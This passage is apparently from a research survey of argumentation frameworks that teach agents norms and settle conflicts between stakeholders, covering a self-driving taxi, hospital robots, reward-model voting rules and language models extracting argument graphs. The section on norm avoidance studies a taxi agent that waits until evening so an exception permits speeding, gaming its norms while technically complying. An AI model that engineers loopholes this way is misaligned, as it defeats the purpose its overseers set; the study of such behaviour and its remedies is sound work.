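The filter alone stopped Pac-Man from eating ghosts but ruined its play. Neufeld compares it to a car that detects only at the gate that it may not cross private land, and has to turn back when it could have planned another route. Counting violations in training lets the agent plan ahead, but it still ate a ghost in about one game in seven. Combining the two methods gave the best results on every measure except ghosts eaten, and even then the agent ate almost none. These results are a good reason to keep checking the agent's actions after training when a norm must hold.

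The supervisor has trouble with obligations that apply only after a violation. Suppose the robot must wait outside the ward, but if it does go in, it must go slowly. The duty to wait forbids entering at any speed, so entering slowly and entering fast get the same penalty, and the robot has no reason to slow down. Neufeld suggests that graded penalties might help.

### Judges that turn graphs into rewards

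AJAR, the earlier framework by Alcaraz and co-workers, takes its scores from argument graphs. It assigns a judge to each moral value, and each judge has its own graph. For environmental sustainability, "low gas emissions" counts in the agent's favour and "high gas emissions" counts against it. "Not often activated" counts neither way, but it attacks "high gas emissions". After each action, the judge keeps only the arguments whose conditions hold and computes the grounded extension. One possible score is

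favourable arguments / (favourable arguments + unfavourable arguments),

counting only accepted arguments, or ½ if there are none of either kind. The framework then combines the judges' scores with the task reward.

Two accepted arguments for the agent and one against give a value of 0.67, no matter how serious the one against is. The judges also don't exchange arguments. If the judge for patient safety had information about an emergency, the judge for infection control could not use it, and the designer would see their disagreement only as two numbers to combine.

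### From the taxi's state to its choice

In the thesis, Alcaraz proposes π-NoCCHIO, an architecture that combines these three designs. It uses Jiminy's avatars, Neufeld's separate estimates of reward and violations, and AJAR's arrangement in which judges score what a learner has just done. The avatars now debate whether each norm is in force in the state the agent has reached, rather than what the agent should do.

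The running example is a self-driving taxi with two avatars, one for the taxi company and one for law enforcement. For the speed limit, the judgement goes as follows:

1. State: The taxi has stopped on a city road at 16:23. It is in service, there is little traffic, and a car park nearby has free places.
2. Facts: A program turns the readings into statements such as "in the city", "stopped", "on the road" and "no traffic".
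3. Arguments: The company's avatar uses "no traffic" as an argument for an exception to the speed limit. The law's avatar uses "in the city" to argue that no exceptions apply there.
4. Graph: The arguments form the chain "no exceptions in cities" → "no traffic" → "do not speed".
5. Status: The grounded extension contains "do not speed", so the norm is in force. The taxi is standing still, so it has not broken the norm and scores 0.

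The same steps apply to the norm against stopping on the road. The company argues that taxis may stop, but the law's avatar replies that there is parking nearby, which reinstates the ban. The taxi has stopped, so it scores −1.

Over many such steps, the taxi learns what to expect from each action. In a second example, a customer is waiting beside the road and there is again parking nearby. The speed limit is 50 km/h, and the taxi has these estimates:

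| Action | Expected reward | Expected violations |
|---|---|---|
| Stop here | 100 | 1 |
| Drive to the parking place at 30 km/h | 40 | 0 |
| Drive there at 50 km/h | 60 | 0 |
| Drive there at 70 km/h | 80 | 1 |

The taxi first keeps the actions with the fewest expected violations, which are driving at 30 and at 50. It then drives at 50 because that has the higher reward.

If two arguments attack each other, the one whose supporter ranks highest among the stakeholders wins. If the norm's status is still undecided, π-NoCCHIO treats the norm as not in force. This default is risky because if infection control and the ward staff were deadlocked over whether the robot may enter, it could go in without penalty. A hospital would probably want the opposite default for its most important norms.

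The designer can remove the avatars once training ends, which keeps the stakeholders' reasoning private and saves a little computing time (finding the grounded extension of a graph with 2,000 arguments took about 6 milliseconds). An investigator could reconnect them after an accident to see which norms had been in force. But without the avatars, the agent cannot take in a new argument. Alcaraz partly makes up for this by letting an operator switch a norm on or off and training the agent to respond to the switch. A new norm would still require retraining. Because an attacker might reach the switches, the designer can leave sensitive norms without a switch.

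### Why norms rank above reward

Alcaraz considers simpler ways to combine norms with reward. Subtracting a penalty for each violation fails if rewards have no upper limit. Multiplying the reward by zero after a violation makes two violations no worse than one, and it helps an agent whose reward was negative. If the robot is about to lose 20 points for a late delivery, it could erase the loss by breaking a norm.

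The argument against penalties is weaker when rewards are limited, because a large enough weight can then put the norms first. Neufeld got the same behaviour from adding penalties to the reward as from ranking the norms above it. But the right weight depends on the environment, as it did in Dargasz's bridge world. A ranking doesn't require calculating a weight, and it still holds if the hospital later awards 1,000 points for a delivery.

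Ranking can be too strict, however. Suppose one action has no expected violations and earns 10 points, while another has 0.2 expected violations and earns 15. Under the strict rule, the agent always takes the first, even if the difference in violations comes only from error in its estimates. Alcaraz therefore also tested a rule that keeps every action whose expected violations are within a set margin of the minimum. With a margin of 0.3, the agent takes the second action. The margin applies to each decision separately, so it does not limit total violations over a whole journey.

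In their basic version, both rules treat all violations as equal, so entering the ward once counts as better than blocking a corridor twice. Alcaraz suggests weighting the norms differently or ranking them, but someone would still have to compare them.

### Results in the taxi world

The tests used a ten-by-ten grid with three norms: keep off the pavement, do not speed, and do not stop on the road. The taxi earns 100 points for delivering a passenger and loses a little for each move. It can pick up a passenger on the road, or one at a parking place for a 5-point penalty. Each agent trained for two million steps, which took about ten minutes on a laptop. Alcaraz then watched a run of each agent's final policy.

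| Environment | What is different | Strict rule | Rule with a margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Taxi-A | Basic version | 77 points of a possible 79, violations avoided | Same |
| Taxi-B | Waiting is free before the pick-up, which earns a bonus | 140.5 points, the maximum, with no violations | Same |
| Taxi-C | The speed limit sometimes applies despite an exception | Complied, no score given | Same |
| Taxi-D | A short cut crosses the pavement | No short cut | Took the short cut: one violation, higher reward |

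The thesis describes the two rules together in the first three environments. The two missing points in Taxi-A came from a needless step back, because the taxi could not tell exactly when the time of day would change. In Taxi-D, the margin was large enough to allow one violation. (The thesis reports that the strict agent "stayed on the pavement", evidently a slip for the road.)

These results show that an agent can learn norms with exceptions, and exceptions to those exceptions, from a graph's verdicts. They provide little evidence about settling conflicts between stakeholders. The largest of the three graphs has four arguments, and every attack runs in one direction, so the stakeholders' ranking was never used. A programmer could have written the same norms as a few nested conditions, such as "do not speed, unless you are late and outside the city". Alcaraz did not compare the graphs with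 such conditions.

### Bringing about the exception

Despite its perfect score in Taxi-B, the agent exploited an exception to the speed limit. The taxi company's avatar counts a taxi with a passenger in the evening as late, and a late taxi may speed. Waiting before the pick-up carried no penalty, so the agent waited for evening and then drove fast. It broke no norm, because the exception had defeated the speed limit by then. Alcaraz calls this norm avoidance. A hospital robot might do the same by pressing the emergency button outside the ward, if its controls allowed that.

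In the definition, a step counts as norm avoidance if it goes against a norm that an exception has defeated, and the agent lacks a good excuse. There are two excuses:

- Something other than the agent brought about the exception, and the agent could not reach its goal while complying with the norm.
- The exception arose while the agent was reaching one of its goals in a fully compliant way, and no compliant route to that goal would have left the norm in force.

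As worded, the definition seems to require both excuses, but the thesis's own test cases accept either one.

An agent is responsible for an exception if another available action would have made it less likely. To measure this, the agent learns a further estimate, of how likely each norm is to lose its force. The simplest remedy, called Lex, then ranks three aims:

1. Commit as few violations as possible.
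2. Comply with any norm whose exception you brought about yourself.
3. Earn as much reward as possible.

A second remedy, Lex-C, adds two aims before reward, which are to reach as many goals as possible and then to comply with every norm, even those no longer in force. The third, Lex-O, shares these aims but excuses an exception that arose on a compliant route to one of the agent's goals. Alcaraz used six small environments without randomness to compare all three remedies with a policy that only maximises reward.

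| Case | Most reward | Lex | Lex-C | Lex-O |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The road is blocked, and the only way round is the pavement | Right | Right | Right | Right |
| The road is blocked, but there is a longer legal route | Wrong | Wrong | Right | Right |
| A smart home uses too little shared energy so that it may buy more | Wrong | Right | Right | Right |
| The home leaves energy for its neighbours, and may then buy more | Wrong | Wrong | Wrong | Right |
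| A tram waits until it is late so that it may speed | Wrong | Right | Right | Right |
| A tram waits to serve a busy stop, and can make up the time legally | Wrong | Right | Right | Right |

Lex fails the second case because it treats using an exception as acceptable if it did not cause that exception. In the fourth case, Lex and Lex-C share the energy but then will not buy any, even though sharing was a good reason for the shortage. Alcaraz accepts that some people may prefer this stricter behaviour.

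Lex-O's perfect record is less impressive than it looks because the six cases combine the same factors that the definition uses, so the test mostly checks that Lex-O implements the definition. The evaluation does not revisit the taxi example that revealed the problem. Lex-O also relies on the designer's list of goals to decide what counts as a good reason. If the list includes helping neighbours, the home may buy energy after sharing; otherwise, the same conduct counts as avoidance. The method also misses cooperation between agents. One robot could press the emergency button for another, and the robot that entered would not be responsible for the exception.

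Neufeld had raised a closely related issue. A parent who speeds to get a dying child to hospital deserves no penalty, but an agent whose actions created the conflict may deserve one. The supervisor treats both as fully compliant.

### Settling conflicts before deployment

A designer could instead remove the conflicts before the agent starts work, so that it never has to reason about them. *Policy-Adaptable Methods For Resolving Normative Conflicts Through Argumentation and Graph Colouring* (Joyce, 2020) represents each norm as a point and links the norms that conflict. A standard algorithm then colours the points so that no two linked points share a colour, which means the agent can adopt all the norms of any one colour without conflict. The program scores each of these sets and keeps the best one.

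The score can follow legal principles, such as preferring the newer norm, the norm from the higher authority or the more specific norm. For each norm of a given colour, the program counts the conflicting norms which that norm outranks, then adds these counts to get the colour's score. Joyce proves that the chosen norms always form an admissible set. This follows easily because all the attacks are mutual, as they were in the maze experiment with preference labels. A second version adds any remaining norms that do not conflict with the chosen ones. This makes the result a complete extension, an admissible set that contains everything it defends.

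Scoring whole colours can drop the most important norm. Suppose a hospital rule conflicts with one law, which outranks it, and with three ward rules, which it outranks. With two colours, the hospital rule gets one colour and the other four norms get the other. The hospital rule's colour scores 3 because the rule outranks three norms that conflict with it. The other colour scores 1 because the law outranks only the hospital rule. The program therefore keeps only the hospital rule and drops the law. A preference-based argumentation framework would keep the law and the three ward rules, because the law would defeat the hospital rule and so reinstate the ward rules.

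Joyce tested the method on random sets of 16 norms. It kept more norms than random removal did, but fewer than a preferred extension. Adding the leftover norms increased the number kept when the score used a ranking, but did not improve the result when the norms' importance counted.

Dropping a norm permanently is also a crude solution. In the smart home, it would mean deciding today that the house will always call the police, or never will. Joyce therefore also proposes curtailment, which keeps the lower-ranked norm wherever it does not conflict with the higher-ranked one. If one norm requires work from 9 to 17 and another requires lunch from 12 to 13, the first becomes an obligation to work from 9 to 12 and from 13 to 17. In the ward, curtailment would turn a flat ban into a ban except in emergencies, which is the rule the nurse's message started with. The dissertation does not test curtailment.

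Editing norms in advance suits conflicts people can foresee, and leaves them a shorter list to check. π-NoCCHIO also settles conflicts before deployment, but it can learn a different answer for each situation its state describes.

### Who writes the norms

Researchers wrote all the norms in these studies, except in the random graphs, where the norms have no content. Nobody asked a family, a taxi company or a police force to supply its own norms or to say whether it accepted the verdict. Liao and colleagues (2019) expect manufacturers and users to describe their norms in a document, but don't specify its form. Alcaraz proposes a program that learns exceptions from data, which would reduce the work but would not show that the stakeholders agree with the result.

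None of the studies gave the same norms to a language model as plain text. The taxi company's exceptions fit into two sentences, and a model given them might have inferred that waiting for evening defeats the purpose of the speed limit, though it might also have applied the exceptions inconsistently.

Real stakeholders would also have reasons to act strategically. Liao and colleagues (2019) warn that a user who writes norms after reading everyone else's may gain an unfair advantage. Alcaraz expects some stakeholders to hold back arguments that reveal trade secrets or that others could turn against them. Removing the avatars after training protects such secrets only afterwards. A stakeholder could also write an exception so broad that it nearly always applies. The taxi company's avatar came close to this by counting every evening trip with a passenger as late, and no other avatar had an argument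 against this exception outside the city.

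## Weighing the conflicting wishes of several users

Unlike norms, which are either in force or not, people's wishes vary in strength. A patient may slightly prefer a slow robot while the nurse badly needs a fast one. Quantitative frameworks suit such conflicts because they give every argument a strength. Civit and colleagues use one to let an assistive robot decide between two people who disagree.

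### A disagreement over a balance test

The robot carries out frailty assessments, which measure how well older people walk, balance and manage daily life. When a test goes wrong, the caregiver and the patient may disagree about whether to repeat it. The patient may want an accurate result while the caregiver has other patients waiting, or the caregiver may want to repeat the test while the patient feels unwell.

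The graph has two options, "repeat" and "don't repeat", each with a base score of 0.5. Before the session, each person picks the arguments they agree with from a prepared list. The robot adds arguments based on what it observes, such as a risk of falling. A reason for one option supports it and attacks the other. If the two people's preferences conflict, the robot chooses the option that ends up stronger.

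The strengths come from the quadratic energy semantics. For an argument with base score b, let E be the total strength of its supporters minus the total strength of its attackers. The final strength is

b + (1 − b) × E²/(1 + E²) if E > 0, and b − b × E²/(1 + E²) otherwise.

Suppose "repeat" has a supporter at 0.8 and an attacker at 0.6. Then E is 0.2, the fraction is 0.04/1.04, or about 0.038, and the final strength is about 0.519. Swapping the two scores gives about 0.481. DF-QuAD gives 0.6 and 0.4 for the same graphs. Squaring E pulls close cases closer to 0.5, but the robot still has to choose one option, so a lead of 0.04 counts as much as a lead of 0.5.

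These strengths aren't probabilities either, as *Contestable Agents for Data Governance* (2026) points out about a similar system. In that system, an argument with no attackers or supporters ends up with a strength between 0.50 and 0.73, even if its base score was zero.

In one of Civit and colleagues' examples, the caregiver opposes repeating tests because too many patients are waiting, an argument with a score of 0.9. The patient wants an accurate assessment, which has a score of 0.7. The option to repeat the tests gets a final score of 0.48, so the robot won't repeat them. Then several patients cancel, and the caregiver lowers the score of the argument about waiting patients to 0.6. The score for repeating the tests rises to 0.505, and the robot decides to repeat them.

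The example works only if the caregiver's 0.9 and the patient's 0.7 are on the same scale, which the framework doesn't ensure. A caregiver who always claimed 0.9 would win most disputes. The researchers suggest adding a safety layer to detect such manipulation. They also consider giving caregivers' health-related arguments higher scores because of their expertise, but warn that this could override patients' autonomy.

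People can also gain influence by splitting one reason into two. In another example, the caregiver argues that the robot sometimes measures badly and that patients deserve a second chance, while the patient argues only that time is short. With every score at 0.5, "repeat" wins 0.6 to 0.4. Civit and colleagues find this intuitive because the caregiver has two arguments and the patient has one, but the caregiver's arguments overlap, and merging them would produce a tie.

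The patient then loses balance, and the robot adds the risk of falling to the graph. "Repeat" drops to 0.495, so the robot decides not to repeat the remaining tests. If the fall risk had started at 0.35 instead of 0.5, the robot would have kept repeating them.

### How much the base scores decide

To see how the graph behaves overall, the researchers tried every combination of arguments with all base scores at 0.5.

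| Who wants what | Combinations | Repeat | Don't repeat | Tie |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patient wants to repeat, caregiver doesn't | All 128 | 1.6% | 92.2% | 6.2% |
| | 120 with a fall risk | 0% | 96.7% | 3.3% |
| | 4 without the fall-risk arguments | 25% | 25% | 50% |
| Caregiver wants to repeat, patient doesn't | All 262,144 | 13.4% | 83.2% | 3.4% |
| | 245,760 with a fall risk | 11.7% | 85.4% | 2.9% |
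| | 8,192 without the fall-risk arguments | 39.2% | 49.5% | 11.3% |

The percentages count combinations of arguments, so they don't predict how often the robot would repeat a test in practice. Any one of four observations is enough to signal a fall risk, so 15 of the 16 combinations signal one.

The conflict is simplest in the four combinations without the fall-risk arguments, where the patient and the caregiver each have one possible argument. If only one of them speaks, that person wins. If both or neither speak, the result is a tie, and the robot has to ask for more information or use another rule, such as choosing the quicker option. The graph resolves the conflict between the two arguments only if someone has given them different scores.

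Civit and colleagues also varied the base score of the fall risk from 0 to 1 while keeping the other base scores at 0.5. As it rose, the robot repeated tests less often, until it never repeated one after detecting a risk. Under the formula, this happens just above 0.5 when the patient is the one who wants to repeat. At exactly 0.5, the patient can at best tie, and only if the caregiver gives no argument, a single observation signals the risk, and the patient points out that someone is there to watch for falls. This caution may be sensible, but it depends on the base score the designer chose.

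An argument's effect also depends on its position in the graph. With all the arguments active in the second scenario, the fall risk's direct attack lowered the strength of "repeat" by about 0.15, while an attack three links away from the options changed it by less than 0.005. Disproving a remote premise will therefore barely affect the outcome, even if one side's whole case depends on that premise.

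This evaluation is a case study, not a trial with users. The arguments came from design sessions with health professionals and patients, and from observing assessments. However, the researchers set the scores, and nobody used the framework to settle a real disagreement. *Learning Preferences and Resolving Conflicts in Multi-User Personalisation in Human-Robot Interaction* (Civit, 2026) lists user studies as future work.

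### Deriving base scores from a ranking

Most people would struggle to say whether an argument deserves a score of 0.6 or 0.7, but they can often say which of two arguments matters more. *From User Preferences to Base Score Extraction Functions in Gradual Argumentation* (Civit, Rago and colleagues, 2026) proposes calculating the scores from a ranking. A person orders the arguments, putting equally important ones in the same place, and marks each place as "preferred" or "much preferred" to the one below it.

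The program gives the top arguments a distance d of 1. Each ordinary step down adds δ to the distance, and each "much preferred" step adds a larger amount, Δ. If D is the distance of the lowest arguments, and the designer wants scores between a minimum m and a maximum M, the base score is

m + (M − m) × (D − d)/(D − 1).

In the paper's example, a robot must choose whether to feed a patient slowly or fast. The patient ranks safety far above relaxation, and relaxation above enjoyment. With δ = 1 and Δ = 3, safety has distance 1, relaxation 4 and enjoyment 5. If the scores run from 0.2 to 0.8, arguments about safety get 0.8, those about relaxation 0.35 and those about enjoyment 0.2. The slow pace then ends up with 0.54 and the fast pace with 0.40, so the robot feeds slowly. If all the arguments had scored 0.5, the robot would have chosen the fast pace, with 0.505 against 0.5 for the slow one.

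The method assumes that the person can compare every argument with every other, that all ordinary steps are equally large, and that one ratio fits every "much preferred" step. The designer still chooses the range, and the researchers found that such choices sometimes reverse the decision. The choice of semantics sometimes changes it too. In 30,000 random combinations of rankings and settings, two semantics, quadratic energy and DF-QuAD, gave the same pace only 81 to 85 per cent of the time, depending on the range.

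A ranking also doesn't show how much a person cares compared with someone else. Each person's top argument gets the maximum score, whether it is a caregiver's mild concern about the schedule or a patient's terror of falling. This prevents people from exaggerating, but it removes real differences in intensity. The researchers leave a user study and the combining of several people's rankings to future work, so the method doesn't yet settle the conflict between caregiver and patient.

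Preferences should determine the scores of only some arguments. The patient decides how much weight to give safety, but an argument that someone has lost their balance should be scored on the evidence.

### Averages, votes and reliable labellers

In *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026) use voting theory to analyse how training combines conflicting labels. They show that a reward model trained with the Bradley–Terry formula acts like the Borda count, ranking each answer by how often people prefer it to a randomly chosen alternative, if the model has enough data and can score each answer freely. If the designer first replaces each set of labels with the majority's choice, the model instead follows the Copeland rule, which ranks answers by how many head-to-head votes they win.

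The two rules can disagree. Suppose ten members of staff consider whether to repeat a failed test at once, repeat it after a rest, or stop. Six rank repeating at once first, repeating after a rest second and stopping last. The other four rank repeating after a rest first, stopping second and repeating at once last. Repeating after a rest gets 4 votes out of 10 against repeating at once and all 10 against stopping, an average of 70 per cent. Repeating at once gets 6 out of 10 against each alternative, an average of 60 per cent. The Borda count therefore favours repeating after a rest, while Copeland favours repeating at once because it wins a majority in both contests.

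A team that trains a reward model has chosen one of these rules, whether or not it meant to. *Differential Voting* (2026) offers training objectives that correspond to different voting rules, so designers can choose deliberately. But voting rules that use only these labels can't account for how strongly people feel. Halpern and colleagues point out that one comparison per person can't distinguish an indifferent group from one split evenly between strong opposing wishes. Two comparisons per person can be enough under some conditions.

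Another approach is to work out whose labels to trust. Huang, Zong and colleagues (2026), in *Reliability-Aware LLM Alignment from Inconsistent Human Feedback*, object that standard methods treat a 3-to-2 vote like a 5-to-0 vote. They assume each comparison has a hidden true preference, which may be a tie. Their program estimates these preferences from the labels, then estimates each person's reliability, which it uses to refine the preferences. Training then gives more weight to comparisons on which reliable people agree.

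This improved most of their results. For example, one model's win rate on a set of difficult questions rose from 43.7 to 46.6 per cent. But the program classed 29 per cent of the comparisons in one dataset as ties, compared with 12 per cent under simple averaging, and all ties were left out of training. Leaving out ties is a good way to remove careless labels, but in a hospital it could also remove the cases where careful people want different things. Huang and colleagues say that the hidden preference is "not intended to force a single objectively correct answer", yet their program measures a person's reliability by agreement with that preference.

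### When the majority's reason is false

Suppose ten members of staff label a clip of a balance test. Seven say that the robot shouldn't repeat it, because the patient seemed to lose her balance. The other three were in the room and say that it should. They saw her bend down to pick up her glasses, which spoiled the measurement. The arguments are:

- W: Don't repeat the test, because she lost her balance.
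- G: She didn't lose her balance, because she was picking up her glasses.
- M: Repeat the test, because the measurement was spoiled.

W and M attack each other, and G attacks W. Nothing attacks G, so the grounded extension is {G, M} and the robot repeats the test. Seven people believed W, but their number doesn't affect this result. A majority vote favors W, and so does a reward model fitted to the ten labels.

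Estimating reliability could make things worse. If the three people in the room often knew something that the others didn't, they would keep disagreeing with the majority, and the program would rate them as less reliable. *NUTMEG* (2025) criticises existing reliability models for treating consensus as correct, which puts valid minority labels at risk. It models subgroups separately to avoid this, but that helps only if the designer knows which subgroup each person belongs to.

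Quadratic energy can also get this case wrong, because a single attacker can at most halve an argument's strength. If W starts at 0.9 and G has the full strength of 1, W keeps 0.45. If M's strength is only 0.4, "repeat" ends at 0.499 and the robot refuses to repeat the test because of a stumble that never happened. DF-QuAD would reduce W to zero. Quadratic energy's smooth changes suit preferences, but a designer who uses it needs a separate way to remove claims that turn out to be false.

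### When nobody states the decisive reason

Now suppose the caregiver wants to repeat the test to give the patient a second chance, and the patient says only "I'd rather not". The patient feels dizzy but doesn't want to admit it in front of her daughter. In Civit and colleagues' framework, the robot uses her preference to detect a conflict, but only arguments affect the strengths. The caregiver's argument, at 0.5, is unopposed, so "repeat" wins by 0.6 to 0.4.

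If the patient had mentioned the dizziness and given it a score of 0.9, "repeat" would have lost by 0.43 to 0.57.

Labels might work better here. If ten members of staff watched the clip, most might choose to stop because she looked pale, even if they couldn't explain what worried them. Labels can reflect hunches that people never put into an argument, but also their prejudices. Giving the patient's own refusal some weight, whether or not she explains it, would be a more direct remedy.

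### Which disagreements argument can settle

Votes alone don't show why people disagree. *Majority Vote Silences Minority Values* (2026) studied posts that three people had labelled as hateful, offensive or neither, and couldn't determine whether a two-to-one split reflected different standards or one person misreading the post. Asking people for their reasons helps separate these cases, and exchanging reasons can correct mistakes.

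The best evidence comes from paid online workers who discussed their answers in ordinary language. In *MicroTalk*, workers justified their answers and reconsidered them after reading counterarguments. In *Cicero* (Chen, Bragg and colleagues, 2019), pairs of workers argued back and forth instead. On a task that asked what a sentence says about a person and a place, this raised individual accuracy by 16.7 percentage points, compared with 6.8 for *MicroTalk*'s single round. On a word-association task, accuracy rose from 66.7 to 98.8 per cent. Both tasks had right answers, and neither system used an argument graph or a formal semantics.

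In *Resolvable vs. Irresolvable Disagreement*, Schaekermann, Goh and colleagues (2018) studied when discussion leads to agreement. Small groups discussed either the same kind of sentence or whether a product review was sarcastic, and members could declare a case irresolvable. When everyone in a group thought the answer depended on personal taste, the odds of agreement were about a ninth of the odds when nobody did. Unclear definitions and contradictory evidence also made agreement less likely. However, groups were no less likely to agree about sarcasm, the more subjective task. Agreement was also more likely when one member wrote much more than another, so some agreement may have come from persistence rather than good reasons.

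The dispute over the waiting room contains both kinds of disagreement. Whether too many patients are waiting is a question of fact, and the cancellations settled it. Civit and colleagues recorded this by lowering a score from 0.9 to 0.6, which hides the reason for the change. Adding the argument "several patients have cancelled" would have kept the reason visible and let someone challenge it.

If the waiting room really is full, the patient's wish for an accurate result still conflicts with other people's wish to be seen on time. Both reasons are true and neither refutes the other. Further argument may reveal a compromise, such as repeating the test later, but otherwise someone has to decide which wish matters more. Base scores, voting rules and value rankings can record that decision but can't justify it. In some cases, a right settles the conflict without any weighing. For example, a patient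 may refuse a test without giving a reason. A designer has to build that rule in, because no argumentation semantics will derive it from the caregiver's arguments and the patient's silence.

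## Whether argument graphs capture what people mean

The patient who said only "I'd rather not" gave the robot nothing to put in a graph. Most trainers do give a reason, but they leave part of it out because a listener can usually fill it in. Whoever builds the graph has to supply the missing part and may get it wrong. Even when the graph is right, the semantics may accept arguments that the trainer would reject.

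### One sentence, two graphs

Suppose a cleaner stops the delivery robot and says, "Not now, I've just mopped." A technician replies that the robot's tyres grip well on wet floors. That makes three arguments:

- A: The robot should take the parcel into the ward.
- B: The robot should stay out, because the cleaner has just mopped the floor.
- C: The robot's tyres grip wet floors.

The cleaner didn't explain why a mopped floor matters. If she meant that the robot might slip, C attacks B and the graph is C → B → A. The grounded extension is {A, C}, and the robot goes in. If she meant that the wheels would leave marks on a clean floor, the tyres' grip is irrelevant and the only attack is B → A. The grounded extension is {B, C}, and the robot stays out.

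Both readings fit her words, and their graphs differ by a single link. From the first, the robot would learn that it may enter as soon as the floor is dry, and from the second, that it should keep dirty wheels off a clean floor even when it is dry. A person at the door could ask her what she meant, but a program could do so only if it noticed that there were two readings.

Spelling out every premise doesn't remove the ambiguity, because people also disagree about which way an attack points. Rahwan, Madakkatel and colleagues (2010), in *Behavioral Experiments for Assessing the Abstract Argumentation Semantics of Reinstatement*, used this example:

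- A: Alex's car will halt, because its battery isn't working.
- B: The battery is working, because someone changed it today.
- C: Nobody changed the battery today, because the garage was closed.

They treated it as the chain C → B → A, so A is accepted. But "the battery is working" and "the battery isn't working" contradict each other equally. Bezou Vrakatseli, Prakken and Janssen show in *New Experiments on Reinstatement and Gradual Acceptability of Arguments* that ASPIC+ allows a second encoding, in which each premise is also an argument of its own and can attack back. The grounded extension then contains only the argument that the garage is closed, leaving open whether the car will halt.

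Many people seem to prefer the second reading. *Empirical Cognitive Study on Abstract Argumentation Semantics* (Cramer and Guillaume, 2018) reports pilot studies in which 27 students and 14 researchers in formal argumentation judged the attacks in Rahwan and colleagues' examples. The students judged the supposedly one-way attacks to be one-way only 17 per cent of the time, and the researchers 44 per cent. Mostly, they judged them to be mutual. Agreement was much higher on examples that Cramer and Guillaume had written for the purpose, at 74 per cent for students and 84 per cent for researchers. Careful wording therefore helps, but a cleaner talking to a robot doesn't word her explanations to fit an argument graph.

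### How well language models find the links

*Can LLMs Judge Debates?* (Sanayei, Vesic and colleagues, 2025) tested whether language models can recover a graph from a debate. The test used 19 short online debates and the three acts of the play *Twelve Angry Men*, in which other researchers had already marked the attacks and supports between arguments. The models received only a numbered list of the arguments in the order people made them.

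The models had two tasks. The first was to list every attack and support, and a link counted as correct only if the model got both ends and the type right. The second was to rank the arguments by strength. The researchers compared each ranking with the one that QuAD, an older relative of DF-QuAD, produced with access to the full graph.

The table gives averages over four models. The link scores are F1 scores, which combine the share of real links a model found with the share of its proposed links that were real. The ranking scores are correlations, where 0 means the two rankings are unrelated. A perfect score is 1 on both measures.

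| Debate | Arguments | Links, no worked examples | Links, three worked examples | Ranking, plain question | Ranking, three worked examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Play, act 1 | 39 | 0.41 | 0.45 | 0.10 | 0.33 |
| Play, act 2 | 33 | 0.34 | 0.54 | −0.02 | 0.28 |
| Play, act 3 | 11 | 0.33 | 0.70 | 0.25 | 0.43 |
| Online debates | 13 on average | 0.31 | 0.71 | 0.11 | 0.46 |

Worked examples helped a great deal, and short debates were easier than long ones. But even a score of 0.70 is low for a system in which one link can reverse the verdict. In the shortest act, the models found 73 per cent of the real links. If they missed links independently, they would recover both links of a three-argument chain only 53 per cent of the time. The task was also easier than it would be in a hospital, because someone had already divided the text into arguments.

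The four models, which included GPT-4o and Claude 3 Sonnet, date from 2024. Current models are much stronger, so these scores probably understate what a system could do today. But the problem remains. In *CAF-Gen*, the 2026 system in which one agent checks another's graphs, about two-thirds of the first drafts failed the check. And no model, however capable, could tell what the cleaner meant if her words leave it open.

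### Judging strength without the graph

The rankings instead test whether a language model can weigh arguments as a formal semantics would, but without the graph. The models did this only moderately well, and the debate's layout affected their answers.

Sanayei and colleagues shuffled the arguments without changing any attack or support, and gave the reordered arguments to one of the models, Llama 3 70B. With three worked examples, the model's correlation with QuAD fell from 0.45 to 0.34 on the online debates and from 0.35 to 0.17 on the play. The model had evidently relied on the conversation's original order to work out who was answering whom.

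The correlation also varied with the length of the argument. With the plain question, it was 0.42 for the shortest quarter of arguments and 0.11 for the second-longest quarter. Adding three worked examples almost removed this effect, giving between 0.63 and 0.69 for every length. The examples helped less with position, where the correlation was 0.41 for the earliest quarter of arguments and 0.72 for the next. DeepSeek R1, a model designed for step-by-step reasoning, did no better than the others on the play and worse than all four on the online debates.

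This supports computing the verdict with a solver once the links are known. It is weaker evidence that the models judged the debates badly, because QuAD started every argument at 0.5. An argument that nobody answered therefore kept a strength of 0.5, whether it was decisive or silly. A model that ranked an argument lower because of a juror's factual mistake would have scored worse.

### Where professionals' reasoning fits

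Some argument structures have a place for the premise that the cleaner left out. Vink, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *GroundWork*, built a system around six parts of an argument that the philosopher Stephen Toulmin distinguished. The cleaner's remark might divide up like this:

- Claim: The robot should stay out.
- Grounds, the evidence for the claim: The cleaner has just mopped.
- Warrant, the reason the evidence matters: Wheels leave marks on a clean floor.
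- Backing, the support for the warrant: The hospital's hygiene rules say so.
- Qualifier, the limits of the claim: This applies until the cleaning shift ends.
- Rebuttal, a condition under which the claim fails: There is an emergency.

She stated only the claim and the grounds. In GroundWork, a language model extracts such parts from documents and can propose missing ones, but a proposal enters the working graph only if a person accepts it. The system marks an inferred warrant as inferred, so readers know nobody wrote it.

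In one of the researchers' demonstrations, a user examines the claim that a redesigned cancer drug helps patients when added to an existing treatment. The system finds sixteen pieces of evidence for the claim and four against. Twelve of the sixteen come from studies in mice, and none of the documents contains the inference from mice to patients. The one large clinical trial found no benefit, with 27.7 per cent of patients responding to the combination and 36.0 per cent to the existing treatment alone. The user therefore narrows the claim to mice.

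A formal semantics would not have prevented a careless user's mistake here. If all twenty pieces of evidence had a strength of 0.5, DF-QuAD would score the original claim at about 0.53 and accept it. Instead of using such a semantics, GroundWork counts the evidence on each side and has a language model write the overall judgement, so the user has to notice that the mouse studies don't settle the question.

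Vink and colleagues also showed the system to four professionals: a data analyst at a consultancy, a business executive, a practising lawyer and an immunologist. Each spent about an hour discussing their work and watching a guided demonstration. The immunologist said that all of Toulmin's parts occur in immunology papers. The executive recognised the parts too but understood them differently, taking "backing" to mean personal knowledge and "grounds" to mean a new piece of information or a question. The same structure could accommodate both the lawyer, who usually starts from a claim and looks for support, and the analyst, who collects fragments until a picture emerges.

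It helped less in deciding how much a piece of evidence should count. For the lawyer, a Supreme Court ruling outweighs any number of lower-court rulings. The immunologist discounts papers that have not passed peer review, and the analyst has to reconcile a text from 2026 with a diagram from 2019. None of this follows from whether the evidence supports or attacks the claim. The researchers recommend keeping an argument's role, source and weight separate. A base score doesn't separate them, so 0.6 could mean a weak argument from a reliable source or a strong one from a doubtful source. Priorities between arguments handle some of these cases better, as when the doctor's newer report outranked the nurse's older one.

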